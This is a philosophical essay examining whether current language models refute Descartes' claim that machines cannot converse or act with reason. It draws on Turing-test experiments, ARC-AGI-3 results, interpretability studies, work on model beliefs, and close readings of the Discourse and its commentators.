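Descartes imagined an observer who could talk to a suspected machine for as long as he liked. To pass, the machine had to arrange words to respond to the meaning of whatever the observer said, about as well as the dullest person would. Nobody has run exactly this test on a language model. The best controlled evidence about how models converse comes from versions of Turing's imitation game.

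### Five minutes with two strangers

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, reported the first experiments in which a program passed a standard three-party Turing test. A judge exchanged typed messages with a person and a program at the same time, on a split screen, while both tried to seem human. After at most five minutes, the judge had to say which was the person. One experiment used 126 students at the University of California San Diego, and the other 158 paid participants from the research website Prolific.

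The researchers told some models only that they were in a Turing test and should convince the judge that they were human. They told others to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They also entered ELIZA, a 1960s program that picks out words in what someone types and replies by simple rules. If judges could not tell even ELIZA from a person, they were probably guessing.

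The table gives the percentage of games in which judges took the program for the person. A program that nobody could distinguish from a person would score about 50. Jones and Bergen (2026) added a third experiment, with fifteen-minute games, to *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* in case five minutes was too short.

| Program | Five minutes | Fifteen minutes |
|---|---|---|
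| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73 | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56 | 56 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38 | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36 | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23 | 17 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21 | not tested |

Judges usually identified ELIZA as a machine, so they were not just guessing. Yet they chose GPT-4.5 with a persona over the real person in nearly three out of four games. The students, who could question each other about campus slang and places to eat, did a little better than the Prolific workers, but they still chose GPT-4.5 over the person in 69 per cent of its games. Judges still could not reliably identify the person in the longer games, where conversations had a median of 22 messages, compared with eight in the five-minute games.

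Other experiments have given less one-sided results. *Who are you?* (2026) describes a game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a model, then guessed which it was. They were right in 60 per cent of the games against a model, somewhat better than chance. They had only one partner at a time, so they could not compare a model's answers with a person's.

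Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish, because it has less Finnish text to learn from and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the formal language. In May 2026, 36 people questioned ChatGPT 5.2 and another person in games lasting 30 to 100 minutes. In their final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. With so few games, judges who were normally right three times in five could easily have got this result by chance. Their mistakes about colloquial Finnish are more informative. They cited it as a sign of a human writer in 23 exchanges and were right in only two.

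### Passing for human and answering well

GPT-4o without a persona did no better than ELIZA at passing as human, although it could answer questions on almost any subject and ELIZA could answer hardly any. According to Jones and Bergen, some judges chose ELIZA as the human because they did not think an AI would be so rude. Judges were also more likely to be right when they picked a witness as the human for not knowing something, so a program can lose Turing's game by answering too well.

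The instructions for the Finnish game show this too. Segersven and Henttonen had the model write its own instructions for playing a human, which allowed it to forget details and answer evasively, and told it not to understand everything too quickly and perfectly. None of this would help it pass Descartes' language test. A model that first admitted it was a machine and then answered every remark sensibly would pass that test, though it would lose Turing's game at once.

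For the language test, everyday use is better evidence than the win rates. Millière and Buckner write in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026) that models converse fluidly with people on almost any topic.

Some failures do look like failures to respond to the sense of a question. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues discuss an old riddle in *Deflating Deflationism* (2025). A father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon due to operate on his son says, "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. When people changed the riddle so that the mother had died in the crash, models still gave this answer, following the version in their training text.

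This is a failure by Descartes' standard, but people often fail in the same way. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people readily say "two", although in the Bible Noah took them.

False answers are weaker evidence of failing the test, because Descartes did not require a speaker to be right. A model that says the letter *r* appears twice in "strawberry" has still answered the question. Models have had trouble with this count because they may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", instead of as letters.

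Current language models can respond suitably to what is said to them, which Descartes said no machine could do. No number of conversations can prove that a model will respond suitably to everything, but nobody has proved this of a person either. Descartes required only what the dullest of men can do, and such a man is often confused, mistaken or at a loss.

### Proofs and unfamiliar games

The action test is harder to apply, because Descartes expected machines to beat us at some things and fail at others. In the summer of 2026, the model GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to fit this description. It had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks, but it did badly at the simple video games in the ARC-AGI-3 test.

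In the test described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a player has to discover the rules and goal of each game by trying things, and then use them to complete the levels. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with a human baseline, so a player who stumbles on the solution after hundreds of useless moves gets little credit. The test is close to what Descartes had in mind, since a machine with a ready-made disposition for each familiar situation would have none for a new game.

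OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the trouble to the software that connected the model to the games. OpenAI reran the test with software that retained the model's reasoning and condensed long histories to make room for more. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level using the official software.

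Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, did much better. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7 per cent with standard software that let the model carry forward notes it chose to keep, and 99.9 per cent with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. It needed fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of the levels. It also wrote down the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules, in a shorthand of its own.

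The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that both runs used the same model, so the difference between the scores came from the software around it. This is a fair objection to crediting the model alone with 99.9 per cent. It matters less for the action test, which concerns whole machines. We also would not judge a person's understanding of chess by erasing her train of thought after every move.

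GPT-6 Astra is also good at tasks that have little to do with games. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, it scored 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and helped to solve problems that had long been open. It also led in software engineering and in using a computer and its browser. Descartes would have expected this range of work to require many separate machines, but one machine does it all.

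Proofs, programs and games have results that someone can check, but most situations in life do not. Nobody can mark advice to a quarrelling family right or wrong in the same way, so success at proofs and games is limited evidence of how a model would handle such situations. However, models also do well at ordinary conversation, which is open-ended, so their abilities are not confined to tasks with checkable results.

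The evidence is thinnest for bodily action. A language model produces text and needs other equipment to lift anything. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe a Google system called PaLM-E that combined a language model with a robot arm. Asked for a bag of potato chips from a counter, it picked out the right object. This shows that a model can guide a body, but running a kitchen would take a much wider range of actions. Models can also fall short when they talk about physical activity. In a Turing test among rock climbers that Segersven and Henttonen mention, a model got the facts and slang right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

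Nobody has yet shown that one machine can act in all the situations of life as our reason makes us act, so language models have not passed the action test. But Descartes' reason for expecting machines to fail now looks much weaker. He thought a machine would need a special arrangement for each action, whereas GPT-6 Astra learned games whose rules nobody had given it.

### Uneven machines and uneven people

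Descartes believed that a machine's failures would reveal that it had acted without understanding even where it succeeded. People also succeed at some tasks and fail at similar ones. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports a study of more than 400 people who took an earlier test in the same series, a set of visual puzzles. Panels of experts solved every puzzle, but the average individual scored 60 per cent, and nobody concludes from the failures that the average person solved the other puzzles without understanding.

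How well people reason also depends on what they are reasoning about. Millière and Buckner note that people are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they already believe its conclusion. People also find it easier to apply a rule about under-age drinkers than a rule with the same logic about letters and numbers. A 2024 study they cite found the same effects in language models.

Grzankowski and colleagues explain when failure does count against understanding. They imagine a student who does well on her own tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other teachers' tests. The tutor would suspect that she had memorised the answers, because this would explain both the successes and the failures. A failure is weaker evidence when something else explains it equally well. The tokens explain the trouble with "strawberry", and the lost reasoning explains much of GPT-5.6 Sol's trouble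 with games. Neither failure suggests that the model was merely repeating memorised answers when it succeeded elsewhere.

Invented facts may have a similar explanation. People who study a list containing "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream", but not "sleep", often confidently remember that "sleep" was on it. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a model stating something false that fits well with the rest of what it is saying. In both cases, association seems to supply a plausible item that was never there. We do not infer from such errors that people cannot remember or reason.

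The comparison with people can go too far. Models that solve advanced mathematics problems have failed on variants of the question whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers, and we would be astonished if a mathematician did that. Earlier we suspected the *Sphex* wasp because she failed at something so close to what she did well, and the same suspicion is reasonable here. The failure supports the conclusion that the model answered the familiar question by some shortcut, but not the much larger conclusion that its proofs involve no understanding either, unless a thing must have understanding everywhere or not at all. Descartes assumed that understanding was all or nothing because he thought reason was a universal instrument.

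### Looking inside the model

Descartes' observer judged a machine only by its words and actions. Researchers can also examine a language model's internal computations, and they have begun to find out how it produces some of its replies.

Storage alone cannot account for a language model's replies, because a complete list of them would be far too large. But a model might still work by filling in small gaps between memorised examples. It would then do well on questions like those in its training data and badly on the rest. To rule this out, researchers have to show that the model has learned something more general and that it uses what it has learned.

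Millière and Buckner illustrate the method with an example from grammar. Given "The keys to the cabinet", a model should assign a higher probability to "are" than to "is", although the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. The model processes the words by computing numbers called activations. Researchers train a small separate program, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether the subject is singular or plural. If the probe works on new sentences, the activations must contain that information, but the model may not be using it. To find out, researchers remove or alter the information and check whether the model's output changes. In one study, erasing it made the model worse at choosing the right verb, which is good evidence that the model had been using it.

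Researchers can also control what a model learns from. In a 2025 experiment, they trained models only on text in which each verb stood next to its subject. The models still chose the right verbs in new sentences where many words separated subject and verb, a pattern they could not have copied from their training text.

In a similar experiment, researchers trained a small model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, in which players place black and white pieces on 64 squares. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, probes identified each square as black, white or empty from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When the researchers altered the activations to change a square, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. The researchers also left out of its training all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves,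 and the model did equally well on those games.

The model's picture of the board was imperfect. Millière and Buckner report later work suggesting that it used many local rules, some of which conflicted. There is no evidence that it planned ahead by playing out possible moves internally. It tracked the position well enough to predict legal moves, which takes more than memorising sequences but less than playing well.

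In one arithmetic experiment, a small model moved from memorised answers to a general method. Researchers trained it on sums in which the numbers go round like the hours on a clock, so that 9 plus 5 makes 2. At first it memorised the answers in its training data and did badly on other sums. After much more training it could do the new sums as well. Goldstein and Levinstein report that it had learned to place the numbers on a circle and add by moving around it, and that it then lost the parts that held the memorised answers. Pascal's adding machine also added by rotation, but Pascal had to design it, whereas the model learned its method in training without anyone specifying it.

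Another experiment, from 2025, tested inference in several steps. Suppose a short program sets *a* to 7, *b* to *a*, and *c* to *b*. Finding *c* requires following the chain back to 7. Researchers trained a model on such programs, then altered its activations to see which parts mattered. They found that the model stored information at particular places and passed it from one to another along the chain. The same mechanism worked whatever the letters and numbers were. Early in training, the model used shallow tricks that depended on the particular content, and it developed the general mechanism later.

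These small models had narrow training, so they show what such networks can learn, not what a commercial chatbot does in conversation. Evidence about models trained on ordinary text is more mixed. Millière and Buckner cite a 2025 study of syllogisms, arguments such as "all whales are mammals, all mammals breathe air, so all whales breathe air". In the study, language models had a mechanism that handled the form of an argument regardless of its subject. But other parts of the model that held knowledge about the world could override this mechanism when the conclusion was unbelievable. This would help explain why models make some of the same errors as people.

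A model's written reasoning can be a poor guide to how it reached its answer. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they reply, which helps them solve problems that need several steps. But in some experiments, researchers trained models on nonsensical or invalid steps and the models still gave better answers. Asking a model to explain its answer is easier than examining its internal processing, but the explanation is more conversation and needs to be checked against that processing.

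### Whether models believe anything

Rapaport thinks the real nature of intelligence matters less than whether people consider a model intelligent. Descartes would have disagreed, because he wanted to know whether thought produced the words. Philosophers now often approach that question by asking whether models have beliefs and desires.

In the published version of their paper, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that models have internal states that represent the world, but find the evidence on beliefs and desires inconclusive. Besides the Othello and arithmetic experiments, they rely on one about colour. Researchers gave GPT-3, which had never received an image, examples that matched shades of red with the numbers computers use for colours. It could then match shades of blue with the right numbers too, so it must have learned something from text about how colours are related.

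Goldstein and Levinstein think that beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act. If a person says the ferry is safe, then refuses to board it and bets that it will sink, we cannot easily say what he believes. Models can be similarly inconsistent when a questioner changes the wording. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two possible replies as ideas for further research. Each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs. Or one stable aim, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the answers, in which case the model does not always say what it believes.

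Smolin and Wilder (2026) measured this stability in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the hidden enemy in the game Werewolf, and experiments whose results the model had to predict. They made 16 different requests about each case, asking the model how probable something was, for a decision such as whether to test the patient, or whether to accept a bet.

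They then supposed that a single number, *z*, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers about a case. If *z* is the model's degree of belief that the patient is ill, then the chance that it orders a test should rise with *z*. They used the formula

logit(chance of ordering the test) = α + β × logit(*z*),

where logit(*p*) is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), and α and β are the same for every patient. For example, if α is 2.77 and β is 2, the model is as likely as not to order the test when *z* is 0.2, and about 94 per cent likely to when *z* is 0.5. A larger β makes the change from one decision to the other more abrupt.

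Smolin and Wilder estimated *z* from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking of the cases, the predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95 for the most capable models and much lower for weaker ones. Adding a second hidden number did not noticeably improve the predictions.

This is a good answer to the objection that models are too unstable to believe anything, at least for capable models and yes-or-no questions. We can infer less from it about desires, because the researchers told the model what to decide and often what the stakes were. They also found that a model's degree of belief could change while it reasoned about a case, which fits the suggestion that beliefs belong to a particular conversation and not to the model as a whole.

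A common objection is that a model only predicts the next token, so we can explain its replies without mentioning beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this objection works only if the two kinds of explanation compete. We can explain why a woman took an umbrella by what happened in her neurons, and it can still be true that she expected rain. Predicting the next word can itself be a reasoning task. To continue "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", a model has to produce the conclusion of an argument. It might have memorised this one, but its training does not prevent it from learning to reason. Next-token prediction also explains every reply equally well, so we cannot use it to work out which problems a model will solve.

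They are more cautious about consciousness. People have written a great deal about how pain and joy feel, and a model trained on that writing could produce similar descriptions without feeling anything. They accept that we may reasonably attribute beliefs and desires to models, subject to later evidence, but want much stronger evidence before we attribute experience. Descartes counted feeling as well as judging among the activities of the soul, so even a strong case that a model has beliefs would establish only part of what he meant by thought.

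### Words borrowed from people

Some sceptics accept that the replies are suitable but deny that the model means anything by them. On this view, a model is like a library, which can tell us a great deal because people have written the books. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald examine this view and argue that even a new sentence from a model could take its meaning from the human text it was trained on, just as the note at the ferry landing took its meaning from whoever wrote it.

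But people borrow their words too. No one alive today invented the word "ferry", and a child can ask about Peru while knowing almost nothing about it. Some philosophers argue that a word refers to a thing through a chain of use leading back to that thing, and that models could be part of that chain, as we are. If they are right, borrowing explains how a model's words can have meaning and is no reason to deny that the model thinks.

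Emily Bender and Alexander Koller make the objection in another way. They imagine a clever octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages. They argue that when one islander describes a catapult she has invented, the octopus can't know what she is talking about, because it has seen only words. Goldstein and Levinstein are unsure what the octopus could represent. They point out that it might infer what kind of world would produce such messages, as scientists infer things too small to see. They add that the objection applies only to models trained on text alone, and many now take in pictures as well.

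New names are a harder problem for the library comparison. A model can draw a picture with typed characters, name one part of the picture, and use that name later. No earlier writer used the name for that part, so the model cannot have copied the link between the name and the part. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the library view has to become so complicated to account for this that beliefs, desires and intentions explain the behaviour better. They take this as evidence that models have such states, if having them means behaving in a way that those states best explain.

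Sceptics can reject that condition. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) considers a theory that a model's words are about things because the model uses a mapping between its internal states and the world. Even if the theory is right, it doesn't settle whether the model uses the mapping intentionally. The overview finds no strong evidence that models have the kind of agency people attribute to them.

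Cordemoy thought that only a being with reason could agree to give a word a new meaning. If a user tells a language model that "rain" will now mean the miller, the model can use the word that way in its next reply and interpret "it looks like rain" as a warning about the miller. A sceptic may say that the model is only continuing a pattern from human conversations, but must then explain what an intention to use the word in its new sense would add if the model already uses it correctly whenever the miller comes up.

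## Whether Descartes made a prediction or a claim about the cause of speech

A language model is a machine that can converse. Whether this refutes Descartes depends on what he was claiming. If he predicted that no machine would ever converse, he was wrong. If he meant that only a rational soul can produce conversation, then either he was wrong or the machine has a rational soul. The *Discourse* gives some support to both interpretations.

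### Inconceivable or morally impossible

Descartes says that we cannot conceive of a machine that passes the language test, but he says only that it is "morally impossible" for a machine to pass the action test.

Descartes' French is less definite than most translations of the language test. He writes *on peut bien concevoir* (one can well conceive) about a machine that utters words, and then *mais non pas* (but not) about one that converses. Massey translates *bien* as "readily" in the first half of the sentence and leaves it out of the second. A reader who applied "readily" to both halves would take Descartes to deny only that we can *readily* conceive of a conversing machine.

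"Morally" in "morally impossible" refers to a degree of certainty, not to ethics. In *Principles of Philosophy* (1644), Descartes calls a thing morally certain if we are sure enough of it for everyday life, although God's absolute power could make it false. People who have never been to Rome do not doubt that it is a town in Italy, even though everyone who told them so could have been lying. Similarly, someone who reads a coded letter by replacing every *a* with *b*, every *b* with *c* and so on, and gets good sense in Latin, will not doubt that he has found the key. The writer could have used a different code and meant something else, but this is hard to believe, especially if the letter is long. A thing is absolutely certain only if it could not possibly be false, and Descartes ascribes this certainty to mathematical proofs.

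Descartes was already using the term this way in the *Discourse* in 1637, seven years before the *Principles*. Newman points to Part IV, where something is morally certain if doubting it would be extravagant. He adds that Descartes aims at a lower grade of certainty in Part V, where the tests appear. "Morally impossible" therefore very probably means that we can ignore the possibility in practice. Abramson at one point takes it to mean just "not absolutely impossible", which is too weak, since that would make rain tomorrow morally impossible.

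Scholars also disagree about whether the phrase covers speech. Cottingham, in *Cartesian dualism* (1992), thinks that Descartes claims only an overwhelming probability throughout his argument in Part V. Descartes had just said that God can make far better machines than we can, and on Cottingham's reading he cannot absolutely rule out that God could make one that talks and thinks out of matter alone. Wheeler agrees, though he acknowledges that Gordon Baker and Katherine Morris read the phrase differently. He treats speech as a special case of action, so any limit on the claim about action also applies to speech. Abramson treats the tests as separate and simply assumes that the phrase applies to both.

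Descartes also uses the word "morally" before he gives either test. In the English translation of *A Discourse on Method*, machines that imitate our actions "as far as it is morally possible" can still be detected by two means. He therefore seems to have practical possibilities in mind from the start. He also gives only one explanation of why machines fail, so the weaker phrase, "morally impossible", probably covers speech too. This reading is consistent with his calling both means "very certain", because people who have never seen Rome are also very certain that it exists.

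Descartes accepted that he might be wrong about machines. His claim could still be a generalisation from the machines he knew, a prediction about the limits of mechanism, a claim that only reason produces suitable speech, or a claim that speech is a reliable sign of thought with possible exceptions.

### A generalisation or a bet

Every clock, mill and fountain that Descartes had seen did only a few things. If he merely concluded that all machines are like this, he reasoned like a European who had seen only white swans and concluded that all swans are white. One machine that converses would refute him, but it would teach him only that he had not seen enough machines.

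Descartes' reason, though, was that a machine has no room for all the organs it would need. Cottingham and Wheeler therefore read him as making a claim about what matter can do, which Wheeler calls a "scientifically informed empirical bet". Part of the science was anatomy, and in 1639 Descartes said he had been dissecting for eleven years. According to Cottingham, Descartes found only pushes and pulls in the body, no different in principle from those of cogs, levers and pumps, and could not see how a brain could hold enough of such simple parts. Cottingham doubts that the argument holds, given the discovery that the cerebral cortex has more than ten billion connections.

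Cottingham also thinks the bet was careless by Descartes' own standards. Descartes explained gravity by a "subtle matter" that pushes things towards the centre of the earth. When a correspondent took this for the dust that floats in the air, Descartes replied scornfully that its particles were far smaller than those of air, which are themselves invisible. Since he believed in mechanisms this small, he had little reason to say that a brain was too small to hold the ones needed for conversation.

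Descartes sometimes argued without appealing to size, as when he told one critic that he had examined the nature of body and found nothing in it that "savours of thought". Cottingham replies that Descartes would never have accepted this kind of argument from an Aristotelian who found nothing in matter that savoured of fire or life. He would have told the Aristotelian to consider what matter can do when its small parts are arranged in complicated ways.

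In 1992 Cottingham suggested that chess programs might already have refuted the argument, since they respond well to an indefinite range of moves and surprise their programmers. A defender of Descartes could answer that playing chess, like adding, is only one kind of action. This is much harder to say of language models, which converse on almost any subject, so Descartes' prediction has turned out to be wrong.

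Wheeler's account of machines suggests a way to deny that language models refute Descartes' prediction. Perhaps Descartes predicted only that no collection of special-purpose parts could converse, and a language model is a more general kind of machine. But the argument in Part V does not show that such a machine would need a soul to converse, so this reading saves the prediction only by giving up the inference from speech to a soul.

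The loss matters because of how Descartes decided what has a soul. Newman argues that Descartes denied souls to animals on grounds of parsimony, since there is no reason to add a soul if organs can explain everything an animal does. Cottingham compares the human soul in Descartes' science to a "God of the Gaps", which a scientist invokes only where other explanations fail. Speech was the most important gap. A machine that converses removes Descartes' scientific reason for thinking that our speech needs anything more than organs. It does not prove that people converse by the same means, and he had warned against inferring that similar effects have similar causes.

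### Only reason can talk

Descartes wrote that machines' failures would show that they acted from the disposition of their organs and without understanding. This is a claim about causes as well as about whether machines would talk. One can therefore read him as saying that suitable replies to everything can come only from reason. On this reading, a machine that converses is not a counterexample, because anyone who accepts the claim will conclude that the machine has reason.

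Gunderson guessed that Descartes would have drawn this conclusion. In a passage that Abramson quotes, Gunderson imagines that "another Prometheus" has built a convincing talking man. He thinks Descartes would sooner have said that a generous God had given the inventor an extra soul for his machine than admit that we have no souls. The guess is plausible because, as Turing pointed out, denying that God could give a machine a soul would imply a limit on God's power.

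If language models spoke because they had souls, God would have to create another soul whenever someone started another copy of a model. A company can run thousands of copies at once, each in a different conversation, and switch them all off in the evening. On Descartes' view, all of these souls would be immortal. He thought it incredible that oysters had immortal souls, and he would probably have found this incredible too.

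Gunderson's guess also shows how hard it is to test the claim. Abramson notes that Descartes did not think we could observe other people's souls directly, so we have to detect them by the language test. But then nobody could ever discover a talking thing without a soul, because everyone would take its talk as proof that it had one. The prediction that no machine people build will ever converse has failed, but to test the claim that nothing without a soul will ever converse, we would need some other way to detect souls.

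The claim that reason produces speech is easier to investigate if "reason" means only a general capacity, Descartes' universal instrument, and not the immaterial soul he thought possessed it. Researchers can look for such a capacity inside a machine. The claim is not true by definition, because Block's machine, which stores every sensible conversation, would converse without that capacity. It may still be true of everything that anyone can build. Some small models have replaced memorised answers with general methods during training, which is modest evidence for the claim. Those methods run on ordinary computers, so if this version of the claim is correct, reason produces speech, as Descartes thought, but is not immaterial.

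### A sign with exceptions

Descartes may instead have meant that speech is a very reliable sign of thought that could occasionally mislead us. Abramson compares this with a stricter view by means of two logical formulas. In both of them, "nearly certain" means that the believer thinks it practically impossible, though not absolutely impossible, that the claim is false. In words, the formulas are:

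- Conditional-probability reading: of each thing, it is nearly certain that if it passes the test, it is not a machine.
- Turing interpretation: it is nearly certain that, without exception, whatever passes the test is not a machine.

Abramson names the stricter view after Turing because he thinks Turing held his own test in the same way.

A lottery shows how the two formulas differ. If there are a million tickets and one will win, we can be nearly certain that any given ticket will lose, but not that all of them will. Similarly, someone who accepts the conditional-probability reading can treat a talking machine as a rare exception and go on trusting speech in other cases, while someone who accepts the Turing interpretation has to give up the rule.

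Abramson thinks the stricter view fits Descartes better, partly because whoever can build one talking machine can copy it. Suppose there are a million thinking speakers and one unthinking machine that talks. A listener who infers thought from speech will almost never be wrong. But once the makers have produced a million of the machines, the listener will misjudge half the speakers. Descartes surely did not intend a test that would become unreliable if someone made enough copies of a machine. Abramson adds that admitting even one such machine would have required Descartes to give up a whole network of beliefs.

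This seems right about Descartes, who told More that speech was the only certain sign of thought in a body and did not mention exceptions. We can still sensibly hold the weaker view if we apply it with care. When someone sits across a table and talks to us, their speech is as good a sign of a thinking person as ever, because machines that look and move like people are not yet common. A typed message from a stranger is a much poorer sign. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* makes the related point that people could rely on a practical link between language and thought while machines could not sustain a varied conversation, and that language models have disrupted that link.

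Abramson attributes the Turing interpretation to both Cottingham and Gunderson, but they would expect Descartes to react to a talking machine in opposite ways. On Cottingham's reading, Descartes would give up the test, as Abramson himself says, while on Gunderson's he would conclude that the machine has a soul. The formula obscures this disagreement because "not a machine" can mean two things. If it means that nobody built the thing, a language model refutes the formula, but if it means that the thing is not *merely* a machine, Descartes as Gunderson reads him could still believe the formula.

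Newman would reject all four readings, because he thinks Descartes designed the tests only to expose machines. On his view, a language model that passed would refute nothing, and its success would give us no reason to think it had a mind.

### What is left of the five steps

The argument in Part V begins with the premise that even the dullest people can answer whatever anyone says to them. This is still true, apart from infants and a few other exceptions, and a machine's ability to converse does not change it.

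Premise 2, that a machine needs a separate disposition for each response, and premise 3, that no machine can hold enough of them, together imply that no machine can converse. Some machines do, so at least one of the premises is false. Which one depends on what a disposition is. If it is a separate part for each reply, premise 2 is false, because a language model uses the same set of numbers for all its replies. Premise 3 is then true, since no machine can store a reply to everything, but a machine can converse without doing so. If a disposition is a mechanism for each *kind* of task, premise 2 may be true, because a model may well contain many specialised mechanisms. But then premise 3 is false, because one machine evidently has room for enough of them to hold a conversation.

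Step 4, that no machine can converse as people do, is false by the standard Descartes set, the conversation of the dullest of men, because language models now meet it. A defender might reply that a model does not converse "as people do" because it has no thoughts to declare. It may have no thoughts, but premises 2 and 3 cannot show this, since they concern how many replies a machine can give, not whether it means them.

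Step 5 was the conclusion that whatever converses has reason and that reason is not mechanical. Neither half follows any more, though either could still be true. What Descartes cannot do is accept all of these claims together:

- Whatever converses has reason.
- Reason is not mechanical.
- Some things that converse are wholly mechanical.

On Gunderson's reading, Descartes would say that a talking machine is not wholly mechanical, because God has given it a soul. La Mettrie would gladly have said that reason is mechanical. People who think that language models talk without thinking deny that whatever converses has reason, so they have given up the language test. They include many people with Cartesian instincts. A dualist who says that a chatbot cannot think because it is only a machine keeps Descartes' view of the soul but abandons his way of detecting one.

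There is no evidence that God or anyone else has given souls to language models, so the serious choice is between the other two denials. If a machine can converse, we have to accept one of them, but its ability to converse does not settle which.

### The separate argument for the soul

A dualist who abandons the language test needs some other argument for an immaterial soul, and Descartes had several. Cottingham's *The Immaterial Soul and the Embodied Human Being* (2023) examines three. In Part IV of the *Discourse*, Descartes observes that he can pretend he has no body but cannot pretend that he does not exist, and infers that he could exist without a body. In the last of his *Meditations* (1641), he says he has a clear and distinct idea of himself as a thing that thinks and takes up no space, and another of body as a thing that takes up space and does not think. He concludes that he is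 really distinct from his body. He also argues there that bodies can always be divided into parts, while he can find no parts in his mind.

None of these arguments is about speech or what machines can do, so a language model's fluency cannot refute them. But they have other problems. Cottingham points out that a person who knows no chemistry can doubt that carbohydrates exist without doubting that the potato in front of him does, though a potato cannot exist without carbohydrates. What we can doubt about a thing is therefore a poor guide to what it is made of. Antoine Arnauld, who later wrote the Port-Royal grammar with Lancelot, objected that our limited minds might conceive of the mind apart from the body while overlooking a necessary connection between them. To the claim that the mind has no parts, Cottingham replies that we are often aware of inner conflicts, as when reason restrains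 an impulse.

Abramson concludes that a conversing machine would compel Descartes at least to revisit his dualism. This is too strong if it means that the dualism of the *Meditations* depends on the language test. Descartes would have to revisit the argument of Part V, but he could remain a dualist if he still found his other arguments convincing. Losing the Part V argument might still have made him less confident. Cottingham remarks that serious objections to the metaphysical arguments never shook Descartes' confidence in an immaterial mind, almost as if he felt that he had solid independent reasons for believing in it. Cottingham has the argument from speech in mind.

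Anyone convinced by the metaphysical argument of the *Meditations* has reason to distrust the language test. Descartes thought he had proved there with certainty that a thinking thing is not material. If he was right, a language model does not think, unless God has intervened. But it converses, so conversation would not be a sure sign of thought.

The metaphysical argument also cannot replace the test. It starts from a person's own thoughts and, at best, shows him that he himself has an immaterial mind. A Cartesian with no other argument would still face Cordemoy's question of whether other people have minds.

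### How much a reply can prove

How strongly a reply supports the conclusion that its sender thinks depends on how likely the same reply would have been from a sender that does not think. The rule for combining this with what the listener already believed is

odds after the reply = odds before × (chance of the reply from a thinker ÷ chance of it from a non-thinker).

If only thinkers can talk, a non-thinker has no chance of replying suitably, so a conversation proves that the other party thinks, even to someone who began by giving that one chance in a million. Descartes believed that a non-thinker's actual chance was very close to zero. Suppose an unthinking thing had one chance in a billion of keeping up a certain conversation, and a thinker would certainly keep it up. The conversation would then turn odds of a million to one against thought into odds of a thousand to one in favour. Someone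 who began with even odds would end at a billion to one in favour, and so would be practically certain.

Suppose a traveller types a question about the ferry to a stranger, who is equally likely to be a person or a language model. The stranger replies, "Not on Sundays, I'm afraid". If a person and the model would each send this reply one time in fifty, the odds that the stranger is a person remain even. A longer exchange does not help if the two are equally likely to send each reply, because each reply then multiplies the odds by one.

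Small differences between a person's replies and a machine's would add up. If a person were 10 per cent more likely than a machine to give each reply, given everything said before it, fifty such replies would change even odds to about 117 to 1 in favour of a person. A longer conversation might therefore help a judge, although judges in the fifteen-minute Turing tests still could not reliably pick out the person.

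So far the traveller has been trying to tell a person from a model, not a thinker from a non-thinker. Assume that the person thinks, and let *q* be the probability that the model does. If the replies leave the odds even between person and model, the probability that the traveller is writing to a thinker is 1/2 + *q*/2, which ranges from 50 per cent if the model certainly does not think to 100 per cent if it certainly does. A judge's inability to tell the two apart does not by itself determine *q*.

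Conversation can still provide some evidence about *q*. Imagine two models, one that thinks and one that only fills small gaps between memorised examples. Both would answer "How are you?" well, so a good answer to that is no evidence. The traveller might instead ask how to get a grand piano across the river when the ferry takes only sheep. Suppose the thinking model would answer this well 80 per cent of the time and the shallow one 10 per cent. A good answer would then make the odds that the model thinks eight times higher. If the traveller initially put the probability that it thinks at 10 per cent, he should now put it at 47 per cent.

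The figure of 10 per cent is a guess about what a shallow mechanism can do. Descartes made a similar guess and put the figure close to zero. We know much more about machines than he did, but nobody can yet say with confidence how often a model without any understanding would deal sensibly with sheep and a piano. Millière and Buckner use a distinction from cognitive science between performance, which is how well a system does at a task, and the competence behind it. Performance is at best defeasible evidence of competence, because the model's training text may have contained something close to the question.

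*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* offers the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind in words that give too little evidence of one, as people see faces in clouds. The comparison is a useful warning, but it understates the evidence from conversation. Unlike a face in a cloud, a model's reply depends on what we say to it, and something must explain that, even if it turns out not to be thought.

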